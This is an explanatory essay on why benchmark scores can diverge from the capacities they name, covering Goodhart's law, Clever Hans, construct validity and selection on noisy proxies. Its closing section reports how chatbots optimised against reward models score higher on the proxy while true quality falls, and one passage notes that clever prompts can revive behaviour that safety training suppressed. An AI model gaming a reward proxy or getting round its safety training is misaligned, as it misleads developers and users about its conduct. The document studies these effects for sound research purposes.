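# When a test score and the capacity it is meant to show come apart

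## Scores, capacities and Goodhart's law

Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems by giving them a fixed set of questions or tasks, marking the results by a fixed rule and reporting a number, usually the share of items the system got right. The set and the marking rule together make up a benchmark. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a system, buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators want to use them to judge what a system could do if misused. All three treat the score as a sign of a capacity they cannot observe directly, such as skill at programming or understanding of what a sentence means.

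A high score can be poor evidence of the capacity it is meant to show, even when nobody has cheated. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did well on standard tests of natural language inference, which ask whether one statement follows from others. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that three simple rules about the form of the sentences could account for most of this success. One rule was to accept any conclusion that reused enough of the words in the premises. This rule gets many items right, but it also accepts "the cat chased the dog" as following from "the dog chased the cat". When the researchers wrote new items on which the rules give the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. The original score was an accurate count of right answers but weak evidence that BERT could work out whether one statement follows from another.

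### Measure, capacity, performance and proxy

A *measure* is a procedure that turns observed behaviour into a score. A *capacity* is what a system can do across a stated range of conditions; "capability" is the more common term in the technical literature. *Performance* is what the system does on a test, which depends on both its capacity and the test conditions. A *proxy* is a measure that people use in place of something that matters but is hard to observe.

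The definition needs to include a range of conditions because a single test item shows so little. A wrong answer may come from an ambiguous question, a random slip in generating the text, or a marking program that misreads a correct reply. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on using test failures to decide what further training data a model needs, defines capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns the transfer of abilities from one model to another, gives a similar but more formal definition. A model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which suitable prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones,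 which the model can acquire only through training.

Both definitions are based on carefully averaged performance. Linguists and cognitive scientists have long distinguished more sharply between competence and performance, as Noam Chomsky did for language in 1965. Someone who knows English well will still garble a sentence when tired or distracted. The mistake is one of performance, and the speaker's underlying competence stays the same from one situation to the next.

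### When a model has a capability

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have applied this distinction to machine learning, in an account that also covers cases like BERT's. Their running example is a man called Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict doesn't prove much, since he could have guessed, and neither do a few wrong ones in a badly lit room. From this, Harding and Sharadin arrive at what they take to be the working assumption of most practitioners, that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it does the task reliably. For a language model, these conditions include the wording of the prompt, how the software picks words from the model's probabilities, and how it splits text into units before the model processes it.

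Harding and Sharadin think this is too generous. Kevin might have seen every vase in the test before and remembered its label. Or he might be sorting the vases by wear, in a batch where the worn ones happen to be the fakes. In both cases he is reliable but cannot detect forgeries. They therefore add a conditional. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it is reliably true across the relevant questions that *if* aiming at that task best explains the model's output, *then* the output is correct. They call the first half "trying" for short, without committing to the idea that models have intentions.

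They also propose a way to check whether a model is trying to do the task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded to use "the sum of". If the prompt had begun with an instruction to reply 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be right, but it would not change with the numbers. An instruction to name a random number between 50 and 60 may also yield 57 by luck, and then the answer is liable to change under a harmless rewording. An evaluator who follows the protocol discards such outputs and calculates the success rate among the genuine attempts.

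One benefit of the account is that it separates failing from not attempting. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings so that they refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly lowers how often a model tries to produce, say, hate speech, and does little to its success when it does try, which is why a cleverly written prompt can bring the behaviour back. (They treat a retrained model as, strictly, a new model. If very light retraining is enough to bring out a skill, they count that as indirect evidence that the original had it.)

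The account has difficulties, several of which its proponents raise themselves. No test of behaviour can distinguish two abilities that produce the same output for every possible input. In translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so there are few irrelevant changes to test with. A harder case is a model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin can repair the account by requiring that the model could in practice take some action which, if attempted, would usually bring about the result.

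Even so, the conditional can separate memorisation from general ability in cases where the averaged definitions may not. A model that had memorised its test questions well enough to answer slightly reworded versions would satisfy the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* if the evaluators drew all their questions from the memorised set. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it would not have the general ability, though they allow that it might have a narrower one. Similarly, an auction house could rely on Kevin if it only handled vases he had already seen.

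### The origins of Goodhart's law

Nothing so far depends on anyone wanting a high score. Goodhart's law is about what happens to a proxy once somebody does.

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England at the time of these events, describes them in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an entry published on a central banking blog. He grants that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have disturbed the figures anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns were most extreme in the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney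 in 1975, he remarked that a regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. He meant it as a joke, and he says it rested on limited observation and not on any deeper analysis.

Goodhart later described two causes. First, people subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, which is also the core of the economist Robert Lucas's better-known critique of policy models. Second, the authority that set the target also wants to report success, so it may adjust its own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

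The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion by studying social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that he arguably did so first. Campbell's law, in its 1976 version, is that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In his clearest example, a school experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and the contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They argued that they had done what was agreed, because the goal had been defined as higher scores on that one test.

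Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value when the score becomes the goal. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though some of it was comparative. In Chicago, elaborate safeguards protected the vote count and almost none protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell attributed this to the jobs, money and power that had long depended on the votes, whereas very little had depended on the census until recently. Later school results are consistent with his view. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, from an American association of educators, reports that gains on state accountability tests do not appear to carry over to tests with lower stakes.

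The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who built on an essay by Keith Hoskin. Her wording is stronger than either of the originals, since Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell said that more use leads to more corruption. *Selection pressure* is how strongly people choose or train systems, or their outputs, for a high score. The degree of pressure matters in practice because a proxy that is reliable under light pressure may become unreliable when the pressure is heavy.

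### Four ways in which the link can fail

Strathern's sentence also does not explain how the damage happens. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who has a goal, can observe only a proxy for it, and accepts only cases where the proxy exceeds a cut-off. The regulator could be a ministry, a teacher or an engineer. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The *regressional* variant needs nothing more than an imperfect proxy. If a score reflects the goal plus some noise, then choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, has the example of a basketball coach who drafts players on height alone. Tall players do tend to be better, but the tallest candidates will usually be less good than their height suggests. For Manheim and Garrabrant this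 is the most basic variant and no choice of inexact proxy avoids it. *Embedded Agency* presents it as apparently the easiest to beat, because a selector who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount it accordingly. These views are compatible. The discount gives the coach a realistic expectation, but it does not turn the tallest candidate into the best one. (The mathematics of this kind of selection comes up again with reward models.)

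In the *extremal* variant, selection moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read correctly on ordinary days but too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. Anyone who predicts damage from its readings, based on ordinary days, will then underestimate the damage from a severe storm. The relationship can also fail because it was only a rough approximation, good enough in the range where people first checked it. This variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because data from the ordinary range may show no sign of the change.

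In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who wants pupils to learn might, for example, raise the grades in the mark book. Grades had tracked learning because learning produced them. Raising a grade directly produces no learning, so the raised grade is no longer evidence of learning.

The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own goals. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from the historian Michael Vann. The French administration in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they could breed and supply more tails. This case is better documented than the usual example, a doubtful story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

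Goodhart's monetary targets show how hard it can be to tell the variants apart afterwards. The central banks had picked the measures with the best record, and a best record normally includes some luck, so they should have expected a mild decline even if nobody reacted to the targets. But the loss of that luck would only have brought the chosen measures back towards the rest, and they did worse than the rest. A change in behaviour is the more likely cause of that further decline, since financial firms can easily devise new kinds of assets in response to a control.

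### Links that break and links that were never there

In all of these examples the proxy worked at first. Money tracked incomes, and tails came from dead rats. The score diverged from the goal because people optimised for the score. Where this has happened, the two should move together in earlier data, and a new measure that nobody has optimised for yet should track the goal better than the old one.

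A high score on BERT's inference benchmark never depended on reasoning, whether or not anyone cared about the result, because the test items did not separate a system that reasons from one that matches words. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) found the same problem in image recognition and arcade games. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small unintended movements by the person asking. The researchers traced each system's decisions back to the parts of the input that influenced them. They found strategies ranging from naive and short-sighted to well-informed, which the standard scores did not always distinguish. Lowering the stakes would not have helped in these cases. Researchers had to change the inputs or examine how the system reached its answers.

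Cases where optimisation broke the link between score and capacity are not perfectly separate from cases where the test never depended on the capacity. Training is itself a form of optimisation, and BERT presumably acquired its word-matching rules because they improved its performance on the training examples. A test can also work for one kind of test-taker and not for another. An exam that separates students who understand a subject from those who do not may rely on students being unable to memorise a library, which a language model comes much closer to doing. A score has what psychologists call construct validity if it reflects the capacity it is named after, and this has to be shown for the system being tested. The distinction still matters because new questions of the same type may restore the link if optimisation broke it, but will repeat the error if the questions never depended on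 the capacity.

Either kind of gap can make a score too low as well as too high. In 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding test between two updates. The apparent decline came from a superficial change in how the model laid out its code, which the marking procedure could not handle. Such an error does little harm to someone choosing a programming assistant, but it is more serious when the test is meant to establish that a model cannot do something dangerous.

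Whether a score is too low can also depend on which capacity the reader means. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, tests models on the same task under three conditions: with no help, with correct answers to the preliminary steps, and with false answers to those steps. A model might do badly on questions about charts but do well once given the values on the axes. Its unaided score would then understate how well it reasons about charts, but accurately measure whether it can answer questions about them on its own.

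## What counts as evidence that a score reflects a capacity

Clever Hans was a horse that answered questions by tapping the ground with his right forefoot. By 1904 he appeared to add, read, spell, name musical notes and work out the day of the week for a given date. An expert inquiry concluded that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, used no deliberate tricks. The count of right answers was accurate, but what produced them was still unknown. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that found the cause.

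### Trials in which the questioner did not know the answer

Pfungst reasoned that a horse able to read or add should do so whether or not the questioner knows the answer, so he tested each kind of question both ways. In some trials, nobody present knew the answer. The experimenter held up a numeral that only the horse could see, or Pfungst and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear and then asked for the sum. Pfungst alternated these with trials in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse or unfamiliar conditions.

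When the questioner knew the numeral, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When the questioner did not know it, Hans was right in 8% of 49 trials. With sums, he was right 29 times out of 31 when the questioner knew the answer and 3 times out of 31 when the questioner did not. Across all the series, he got 90 to 100% right with questioners who knew the answer and at most 10% right with those who did not. Pfungst attributed the correct answers in the latter case to chance.

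These results ruled out the idea that Hans was reading the cards or adding the numbers himself, but they did not show where he got the answers. The spectators did not seem to be supplying them, since Hans solved only 2 of 21 problems when twenty people knew the answers but Pfungst, who was asking, did not. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders meant to block his view of the questioner while still letting him hear. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

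An earlier, careless version of the same test had seemed to show the opposite, that Hans needed no visual signal. Von Osten had supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans got 72% of those right, and the result was misleading because von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. People who asked Hans a question bent forward slightly to watch his foot, and when he reached the right number they jerked their heads up very slightly without meaning to. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. To confirm this, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. Lowering his head was enough to start the horse tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

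### The likelihood ratio

Hans's score of 98% was poor evidence that he could read, because a horse that only watched people's heads would have scored about the same. In general, the strength of the evidence is measured by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the system has the capacity divided by its probability if the system lacks it. Multiplying the odds that the system has the capacity before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

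Suppose that half of 200 systems have some capacity. A test passes 90% of the systems that have it and 30% of those that do not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Of the 120 systems that pass, 90 have the capacity, so a pass raises the probability that a system has it from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that the systems without the capacity can memorise the answers, and 90% of them pass too. The likelihood ratio falls to 1. Half of the 180 systems that pass have the capacity, so a pass leaves the probability at 50%. The test is an *informative measure* in the first case and an *incidental* one in the second, even though the systems with the capacity do equally well in both.

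How common the capacity is also matters. If only one system in ten has the capacity, passing the original test raises the probability that a system has it from 10% to 25%, so most of the systems that pass still lack it.

Optimising for the score mainly raises the pass rate among systems that lack the capacity, because most systems that have it already pass. Systems without it may start to pass because they were trained on similar items, for example, or because their training data contained test questions or answers (contamination). If their pass rate climbs from 30% to 60%, the probability that a passing system has the capacity can fall from 75% to 60%. Optimisation may also give a system the capacity, as developers hope, but they cannot tell from the score alone whether it has.

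The same rule shows why some details that seem to reveal a capacity are not evidence of it. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, which many observers took as a sign of high intelligence. Von Osten bent further forward when he asked for a large number, and Hans tapped faster the further the questioner bent, so a horse with no idea of number would have behaved in the same way.

The same cards became an informative test when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was wrong in 92% of those trials. If a horse that could read would have been wrong in only 2% of them, as Hans was in the ordinary trials, then a single wrong answer is 46 times as likely from a horse that cannot read as from one that can.

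Evaluators of AI systems can rarely get such figures. To know how many models without reasoning ability pass a reasoning test, they would first have to know which models lack it, which is what they were using the test to find out. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as openness to experience, and have given three main answers to the question of what makes a test valid.

### Three accounts of construct validity

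*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) followed an American Psychological Association committee's attempt to specify what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. It proposes judging a test against a *nomological network*, a web of lawlike relations that connects unobservable attributes with one another and with things people can observe. For instance, a theory may predict that people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit the relations in the network. On this view, the word "reasoning" means whatever attribute has those relations.

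From 1989, Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of what people conclude from a score or do with it. A score may justify one use but not another, so each use needs its own argument. Messick held that this argument must also cover the ethical consequences of the use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this approach to machine learning in four steps. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

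*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort images into fixed classes, to show that broader claims need more evidence. To estimate a model's accuracy on further images of the same kind, researchers need only enough test images, drawn at random from one source and independent of the model. To conclude that the field is getting better at classifying images in general, they also need evidence that the gains carry over to other collections and that ImageNet's task fairly represents the general one. The paper makes the same point with a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because that claim goes much further beyond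 what the test measured.

In the third account, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. They see the field as preoccupied with meaning and correlation instead of existence and causes.

All three accounts reject Hans's scores as a measure of arithmetic. For Borsboom and colleagues, it is enough that the scores varied because people moved their heads. Kane would accept a narrower conclusion, that Hans was very good at seeing small movements. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would point out that arithmetic should not depend on what the questioner knows, but that expectation can be tested only if someone has already put it into the network.

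### Networks or causes

The accounts differ more sharply over language models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best foundation for testing these models. He objects that Messick and Kane give little help in saying what a test measures. But Kane accepts that conclusions about theoretical attributes usually need the support of a nomological network.

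Freiesleben argues that the causal account assumes too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Defenders of the account might appeal to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular components inside it, but Freiesleben replies that the results so far mainly concern narrow matters, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. To support the causal account for a capacity like reasoning, researchers would have to reliably match internal structures to the whole pattern of behaviour that the word covers.

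Defenders could instead accept that nobody can yet measure reasoning in a language model. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because people need words like "reasoning" to describe and predict what models do. Defenders could also define the capacity as the behaviour itself. But one piece of behaviour does not generally cause another, so this leaves only a pattern of associations between behaviours, which is close to what the network account already offers.

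Freiesleben's own proposal starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which divides reasoning into narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence, and predicts how reasoning relates to other broad abilities. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score and check whether it correlates with other scores as the theory predicts. He accepts that a theory of human minds may not fit language models. When theory and data conflict, the data don't show which is wrong, though he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

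He also quotes Borsboom and colleagues' objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". He answers that real causes would produce correlations, so the right correlations are at least necessary. Even where no such cause exists, a good fit partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology.

The best reply in defence of the causal account is that a shared cause of the wrong kind can also produce orderly correlations. Hans's scores for spelling, sums and music all rose when the questioner knew the answer and fell together when he did not. Somebody who recorded only the scores could have mistaken this for general intelligence. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden add, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, that a statistical model of differences between people does not show what goes on inside any one of them. To draw causal conclusions about an individual,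 researchers have to model that individual's own processes. By the same reasoning, correlations across thousands of language models would not establish what produces the answers of the one model a hospital wants to use.

On this view, interpretability results are the right kind of evidence, but so far they are too narrow to support broad claims. If researchers found the mechanism a model uses to add, and altering it changed the model's answers, they could call an addition test valid for that model and withhold judgement on reasoning.

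Freiesleben is right that people will go on talking about reasoning before anyone has found its mechanism, and a network specifies which tasks the word should cover. But people mostly want capability scores to predict what a model will do in new conditions, and a correlation with an unknown cause may not hold there. The causal question is hard to avoid for that purpose. The two kinds of account can also be combined, as when Freiesleben and Zezulka treat Borsboom's as a view of what validity is and Kane's as a view of how to establish it.

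### What benchmark makers report

Most designers of AI benchmarks have not had to choose between these accounts, because nobody has required them to defend their scores in such detail. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing to 2,189, and a small language model screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers made the final selection and answered 21 questions about each article.

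Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for a similar capacity.

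Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, from defining the phenomenon to analysing models' errors, and show with examples why they matter. In a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, the setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a score on a benchmark built from its questions is weak evidence of how a model copes with awkward ones. They judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid measure of school mathematics. Its creators also present it as a way to probe informal reasoning, but that claim needs more support because the problems require reading comprehension as well as logic. The review also describes how Goodhart's law can operate without bad faith, because when many groups try to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that suit it survive.

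The percentages describe what authors reported, and a benchmark with no stated defence may still be good. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. In most cases only one reviewer read an article closely, and agreement was moderate in a sample that two people read (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The exact figures therefore call for some caution, but these limits hardly affect the broad finding that nearly half of the articles gave no reason to think the score meant what its name implied.

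### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same capacity *convergent* evidence. Two tests of mathematical skill, for example, should rank models in roughly the same order. *Discriminant* evidence comes from weaker agreement between tests of different capacities. If a mathematics score correlated as strongly with a history score as with another mathematics score, there would be little reason to think it measured mathematical skill in particular.

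Kearns (2025) looked for both kinds of evidence in the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* is a master's thesis by the review's second author. The correlations below compare how the tasks rank the models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| "Penguins in a table" and "Reasoning about colored objects" | 0.93 |
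| Average over all pairs of tasks | 0.64 |
| Average over all pairs, after allowing for model size | 0.48 |
| "Sports understanding" and "Web of lies" | 0.11 |

The first pair is good convergent evidence, because both tasks require a model to recall the attributes of items in a list. The last pair shows that scores on unlike tasks can diverge, as discriminant evidence requires. But the average of 0.64 is high for tasks ranging from sarcasm to geometry, which suggests that something besides the specific skills is raising or lowering all the scores together.

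One candidate is size, which Kearns measures by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The usual statistical method in psychology assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities plus some error. On these data, it produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor in language models and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that the factor is a stand-in for size because it rises with the number of parameters.

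His alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, separates the two. In simplified form it has two steps:

capability = (effect of size × log of the number of parameters) + remainder

score = (weights × capabilities) + error

The remainder allows two models of equal size to differ in ability, and the error term allows a score to be inaccurate because of a quirk of the task. Kearns also adjusted the scores for guessing and for the S-shaped curve they tend to follow as they rise. He then found three main capabilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. The first is strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third in keeping track of several steps. Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before.

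Kearns's evidence that the general factor was only model size is weaker than he suggests. Size explained a little under half of the variation in that factor, and if larger models really do have more general ability, the factor would rise with size too. When he left size out but kept the adjustment to the scores, the three main capabilities were almost unchanged, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the adjustment seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size did, however, improve the balance between accuracy and simplicity by two standard criteria.

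Kearns also tested whether the capabilities from his analysis could predict scores on a task left out of it. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, he used the weaker 80% of results to predict the strongest 20%. His average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for an existing method that also summarises benchmark scores and 3.561 for model size alone. The advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Kearns does not claim that the capabilities cause the scores, but suggests that researchers could test this by intervening on the parts of a network linked to each capability.

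### Five checks

Correlations alone therefore do not show whether a system without the capacity would have scored just as well. Researchers can test this more directly in five ways, some of which Pfungst had already used.

One way to test whether a score reflects a capacity is to remove a cue that could produce the score without it. Pfungst tested the horse Hans with blinders and with questioners who didn't know the answers, and researchers tested BERT on sentences where word-matching gives the wrong answer. This method requires someone to suspect the cue first. The change must also leave the real task intact, which is why it mattered that Hans still did well in blinders when he could see the questioner.

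The natural way to check for memorisation is to use new questions. Models did significantly worse on a new set of questions written to resemble GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. But new sums would not have exposed Clever Hans, who would have done as well on them as on familiar ones if the questioner knew the answers.

Researchers can also compare scores with outcomes outside the test. Freiesleben's example is a firm that picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. The firm should check whether models with higher scores fill in forms better. A close match would justify using the score for that purpose, even if nobody could explain the match.

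Intervening on the supposed cause tests why a subject gives the right answer. When Pfungst moved his own head, the horse Hans's answers changed accordingly. In a language model, researchers can alter an internal component that they believe carries out the task and see whether the answers change as expected. Without such a test, they can't rule out that the model reaches the right answer without using the capacity, a problem known in introspection research as causal bypassing.

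The remaining check is to give the test to a system known to lack the capacity. This directly measures how likely a system without the capacity is to get a given score, which is the figure usually missing from the likelihood ratio. Random guessing provides a minimum, 20% on questions with five options, but a better comparison is a system that has had the same chances to pick up shortcuts. For BERT's inference benchmark, that could be a program that only counts the words the sentences share. If the program scores nearly as well as BERT, the benchmark is poor evidence that BERT understands the sentences. If it scores much worse, the designers have ruled out that shortcut, but not shortcuts the program can't use.

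## Picking the highest score: reward models and Chatbot Arena

Developers usually train several versions of a model, or have a model write several answers to the same question, and keep whichever scores highest. As in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, this selects for luck as well as quality, so the winner's score will on average be too high even if each score was unbiased. This is called the optimizer's curse, for which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* cites Smith and Winkler (2006). The size of the excess and whether stricter selection still finds better candidates both depend on how the errors are distributed.

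### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose that each candidate has a true value G, that the test adds an independent error e, and that developers see only the score M = G + e. Suppose also that G and e both follow normal distributions centred on zero. The average true value of candidates that score m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

where Var stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. To derive this, call the fraction b and look at the remainder G − bM. Its covariance with M is Var(G) − b(Var(G) + Var(e)), which is zero for this value of b. For variables built from independent normal ones, as these are, zero covariance means independence. Knowing the score therefore gives no information about the remainder, which averages zero, and the expected true value is bm.

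If the true values have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors one of 10, the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from true values is 400/500, or 0.8. Candidates that score 50 points above average then have true values 40 points above it, on average, and the other 10 points are luck. For candidates that score 100 points above average, the split is 80 and 20. Stricter selection therefore raises both the expected true value and the amount by which the score overstates it. Under these assumptions, picking the highest score is still the developers' best choice, even though they should expect the true value to be lower than the score.

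*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how well the score still ranks the candidates that survive selection. With normal distributions, the correlation between score and true value among the survivors falls towards zero as the selection bar rises, but extremely slowly. The score gets worse at ranking the survivors, but raising the bar still increases their average true value.

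### When the errors have heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so very large errors occasionally occur.

Suppose candidates' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the test is exact except for a marking fault that adds 100 points to one candidate in a thousand at random. The top 10% of candidates by score have an average true value of about 17, and the top 1% average about 24. But the top 0.1% all have the fault, and their average true value is zero, no better than if the developers had picked at random. Because every fault in this example is the same size, even stricter selection would eventually start to find the best of the faulty candidates, and the average would rise again.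 With a heavy-tailed error, there is always a rarer and larger fault, so the average may never recover.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that true value and error are independent and that developers accept any candidate above a threshold. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, then raising the threshold without limit brings the average true value back to that of unselected candidates. Nearly all the very high scores come from one huge error and not from a good candidate with a moderate error. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit. (The word "catastrophic" echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill entirely while learning another. As the forum post *When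 is Goodhart catastrophic* makes clear in its discussion, it does not mean that outcomes become infinitely bad.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several combinations. A power law is a kind of heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x.

| True value | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection on average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises to a plateau |
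| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising, with the score an ever better guide |

The fall in the third row comes from a property of power laws. The larger an error must be to pass a threshold, the further it exceeds that threshold on average. A poor candidate needs a large error to be accepted, so the poor candidates that are accepted tend to pass by a wide margin. The highest scores among accepted candidates therefore go disproportionately to the worse ones.

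El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the true value is bounded and the error follows a power law, selecting fewer than the top 14% by score can be counterproductive, even if score and true value correlate at 0.99. In one of their examples, where the true value also had a long tail, the harmful effect appeared only when selection was as strict as about one in four million.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes these outcomes without requiring the error to be independent of the true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises the results as three regimes: *benign*, when the true value has a heavier tail than the error and more optimisation still helps; *weak*, when more optimisation becomes useless; and *strong*, when it does harm.

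Dropping independence matters because a real proxy's errors are often largest for the worst candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has a thicker tail where the true value is lower. Stronger selection on the proxy then lowers the average true value without limit. They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure and the users' actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting gave a satisfaction of 56,539, but the setting that scored highest on the designers' measure gave only 986. The simulation is a toy model, as its creators stress, but it shows that a good overall correlation does not guarantee that the top-scoring candidate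 is good.

### Curves measured with a stand-in for human judgement

Companies that build chatbots face this problem when they use *reward models*. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The company then optimises the chatbot for the reward model's score, as a proxy for human judgement. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, further training makes the chatbot write high-scoring answers more often.

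To find out when this stops helping, researchers need the true value at every stage, but fresh human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, and kept the rest for checking. They then optimised a chatbot for each proxy's score and also recorded the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

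They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original one. For each answer, this takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised chatbot is to give it, and then averages over the answers the optimised chatbot gives. For best-of-n sampling the divergence has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

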